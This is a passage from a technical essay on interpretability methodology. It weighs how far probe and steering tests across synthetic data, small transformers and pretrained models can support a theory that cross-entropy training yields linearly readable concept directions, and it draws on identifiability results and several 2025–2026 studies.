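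| Pass | Fail | Fail | The algebra is right, but transformers don't find the solution it describes |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The ranking works as an empirical rule, but the derivation doesn't explain why |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The match in small transformers is luck or depends on one particular dataset |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Something in natural text other than the theory produces the order |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The theory is wrong, or the probe doesn't work |

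The last row shows why every setting needs a positive control. If a probe can't read even the current token from an early layer, its failure to read the predicted directions is not evidence against the theory.

### How much three passes are worth

Suppose someone gives the theory a 30% chance of being right before seeing any results. Suppose also that in each setting it passes with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the conclusion depends on independence. If the three results are independent, belief after three passes is

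(0.3 × 0.8³) / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) = 0.1536 / 0.1592 = 0.96.

However, the three tests may share a flaw. For example, a penalised probe's bias towards high-variance directions could produce the predicted order in every setting. Suppose that, if the theory is false, there is a 15% chance that some shared artefact produces all three passes. A false theory then passes all three tests with probability 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008 = 0.157 instead of 0.008, and belief in the theory reaches only 0.58.

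| Passes so far | Belief if the tests are independent | Belief with a 15% chance of a shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

In the right-hand column, the third pass slightly lowers belief because the artefact always produces a pass, while a correct theory does so only 80% of the time. A fourth pass in a setting with the same flaw would lower belief further, to 0.54. Two passes and one failure would leave it at 0.67, higher than after three passes, because the artefact could not have produced the failure. Real artefacts produce passes less consistently than this, but repeating a flawed test is still a poor way to gain confidence.

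Ruling out the artefact helps far more. A researcher could do this by whitening the representations and checking whether directions with high variance but a low predicted rank are just as readable. If this cut the chance of a shared artefact from 15% to 1%, belief in the theory after the original three passes would be 0.92.

The calculation also overstates the evidence from the synthetic test. In its basic form, that test simulates the theory's own model, so it would probably succeed even if the theory were wrong about language models. If the test passes with probability 0.95 when the theory is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, three independent passes raise belief in the theory to 0.88 instead of 0.96, and nearly all of the increase comes from the other two settings.

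### Rivals that predict the same order

Three passes can't separate the theory from a rival that makes the same predictions. Suppose the commonness-times-usefulness law and a rule based on commonness alone each start with a 30% chance of being right, and each test is equally likely to pass whichever of them is right. After three independent passes, each has a 49% chance, so the other possibilities are nearly eliminated but the two rules are still equally likely.

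Such overlap can easily arise by accident. In the grid of 16 interactions with a six-dimensional bottleneck, ranking by commonness alone selects between three and five of the six interactions that the law selects, depending on how ties are broken. A report that the law's six were the most readable on average could therefore be true even if usefulness played no part. If the law passed one more test on which the two rules disagree, with the same pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, its probability would rise from 0.49 to 0.80.

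### Choices made after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several layers and reports the best one gives a false theory more chances to pass. If each of five layers has an independent 20% chance of passing under a false theory, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Three passes obtained this way raise the probability that the theory is true from 0.30 to only 0.58. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so a false theory's chance of passing rises by less than this, but the researcher can raise it further by also choosing among penalties, prompts and lists of concepts.

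Wang and colleagues show how much one such choice can matter. They asked whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a concept before the concept becomes readable. Their measure, Concept Energy, starts from the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each activation would change the loss. They calculated how much of the gradient lies along the directions that a probe uses for the concept, compared with random directions, and subtracted the equivalent figure for control labels. They then compared the timing of this measure with the steepest rise in readability for their 12 concepts:

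| How they dated Concept Energy | Concepts for which it came first, Pythia-410M | Concepts for which it came first, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Highest peak | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Point at which half the total had accumulated | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Wang and colleagues say they use the first peak because their hypothesis concerns the first time training acts on a concept. They also report all three results, so readers can see how far the conclusion depends on the definition. If they had reported only the first row, the pattern would have looked nearly universal.

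### Quantities that change between settings

The three tests may use different definitions of usefulness. On synthetic data, usefulness follows exactly from the rule that generates the tokens. In small transformers, it may have to include the effect on later tokens. In pretrained models, it may be the rise in loss from hiding a phrase. Each definition is reasonable, but a researcher who switches definitions whenever one fails can make the law pass the test in every setting.

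Researchers can check the method meant for pretrained models by applying it to text from a synthetic process whose true values they know. If hiding phrases doesn't recover the true order of usefulness there, a pass in pretrained models is weak evidence for the law, because the test didn't use the ranking that the law refers to. The same check works for commonness. It takes little extra work, because the synthetic networks and their data already exist.

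### Whether a finding carries over to another model

Marconato and colleagues proved, in their all-or-none theorem, that models with the same next-token probabilities share their linear patterns. The main condition is that the pattern lies in the part of the representation that affects those probabilities. The theorem is relevant to whether a finding in one model should hold in another.

Suppose each representation is a pair (a, b) and every token's vector has zero as its second entry. Then b never changes a token's score. If two models had the same a, but one stored a concept in b while the other always had b = 0, their predictions would be identical. If a doesn't carry the concept, a linear probe could read it in the first model but not in the second.

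Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect its scores, and show that it is the same for all models with the same probabilities. They also note that real models are more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often find parallel directions by plotting the main directions of variation, even though large distortions in the unused dimensions could have hidden them. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, seems to favour regular solutions. A theory of readability based only on the minimum of the loss would leave out this influence.

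The theorem also requires a shared vocabulary and exactly equal probabilities, and separately trained language models rarely have both. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. They construct two models that always agree on the most likely token but arrange the tokens' clusters of representations in different orders. As the token vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the top token, and their disagreement about the other tokens adds less and less to the KL divergence between them.

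In a simulation, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, never exceeded 0.001.

Something similar happened in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional representation several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the runs classified about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In the first, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the second it lay between those for cars and horses. If the clusters form a rough circle, the concept "truck or ship" would be linearly readable only in the first network, because only there could a straight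 line separate trucks and ships from the other classes.

This example is weaker than the theorem because the two networks were equally good but their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log-probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens. They prove that two models within a distance ε have a representational dissimilarity of at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for 4,096 dimensions. On a toy classification task, however, widening the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units reduced both the distance and the dissimilarity on average. Larger models may therefore agree more than the bound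 guarantees.

These guarantees concern the last layer. The later *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) studies approximate identifiability, also for the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends near-identifiability to earlier layers, and the strength of its guarantee for a given layer depends on how much the layers after it stretch or compress distances.

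In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) looked for shared linear patterns in two real models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked each model a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, and trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the representation of the sentence alone. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement. At a middle layer, the probes scored about 0.90 or higher for tense and truth in both models. For the language of the sentence, they scored 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma.

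The difference doesn't refute the all-or-none theorem, because the models' predictions differ too. When asked to name the language, Llama had an F1 of 0.97 against the correct answers and Gemma only 0.59. The difference does show that a concept can be highly readable in one ordinary language model and much less readable in another. A second model is therefore a fairer test of the same claim if it also handles the concept well.

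The choice of sentences may also matter. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), language models' representations agreed more on predictable sentences, with a partial correlation of 0.19. The effect is small, but a test made up of stock phrases could overstate how well a finding generalizes.

### Readability and use

Even a direction that is readable in every model may play no part in what the models do. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) separates three claims that a probe can support:

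- **Weak decodability:** the probe works on new inputs of the same kind.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, still works after a change to the input that changes the concept's value.
- **Steerability:** the model's behaviour changes when someone changes the value that the probe reads.

To test the last claim, the researcher shifts the representation along the probe's weights. The smallest shift that produces a chosen score is

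h′ = h + (target score − current score) × w / ‖w‖².

The probe from the first example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), gave the representation (3, 4) a score of 3. To get a score of −1, the researcher subtracts 4w, which leaves (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction was chosen to make the probe's answer no, so only the model's output can show whether the model uses the direction.

Results for readability and steering often differ. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent relations between words and broader categories. Linear maps recovered the category with about 0.5 to 0.9 accuracy. The success rate for changing the models' word predictions was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, and was often low in Qwen3 14B even where accuracy was reasonable. Liang and colleagues could read relations in technical drawings, but their steering worked no better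 than steering with random directions.

A high probe score also doesn't show where in the network to intervene. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full representation scored at ceiling at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but intervening had the largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, only some layers were readable, and steering along a single direction had no effect.

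A concept can also become readable before a model's behaviour reflects it, and stay readable after the behaviour no longer does. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. The two tests used different sentences, which may explain part of the gap. The model's predictions were closest to the overall frequencies of words at step 256 and then moved away from them, but those frequencies stayed readable.

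### What steering adds

The steering results in *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* show more than readability, but they may not be fully independent evidence. In the derivation, usefulness already measures how much an interaction changes the tokens' scores. If the researchers steered the representation just before those scores are computed, algebra alone implies that the directions the law ranks highest should change the scores most. Steering an earlier layer is a harder test, because the remaining layers could be unaffected by the change or cancel it.

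The result also depends on the size of the step. Suppose a bottleneck has room for all four interactions, A to D, from the derivation. The effect of steering is the typical change in the scores, counting each token by its probability:

| Interaction | Effect of a one-standard-deviation step | Effect of switching it fully on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.14 | 1.41 |
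| D | 0.18 | 0.45 |

B is the most effective with steps of one standard deviation, as the law predicts, but C, which is rare but strong, is the most effective with a full switch. "Most effective" is therefore unclear unless the step size is specified. Selectivity also needs a definition, such as the change in the intended tokens' scores divided by the change in all other tokens' scores.

Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the first entry of a representation holds a concept but nothing later reads it, while the second entry affects the output but is always zero on real inputs. A probe along (0.71, 0.71) reads the concept perfectly. Adding that direction also changes the output, because it moves the second entry away from zero. Both tests succeed, although the network never uses the concept. Steering along each entry separately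 would reveal the mistake. In a large model, one can similarly split the direction into components and test each one, as Tiwari and colleagues did with a truthfulness probe whose direction was already known to affect behaviour.

The opposite test, amnesic probing, removes the information instead of adding to it. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work on this method that found that a probe's score need not match how much a task depends on the information. Removal tests use more directly, because it shows what the model loses without the concept. But if the model has a second copy elsewhere, removing the first may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept was unused.

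The abstract of the cross-entropy study reports no steering results for pretrained language models. Its claim about these models covers what a probe can read, but not whether the models use the directions the probe reads.
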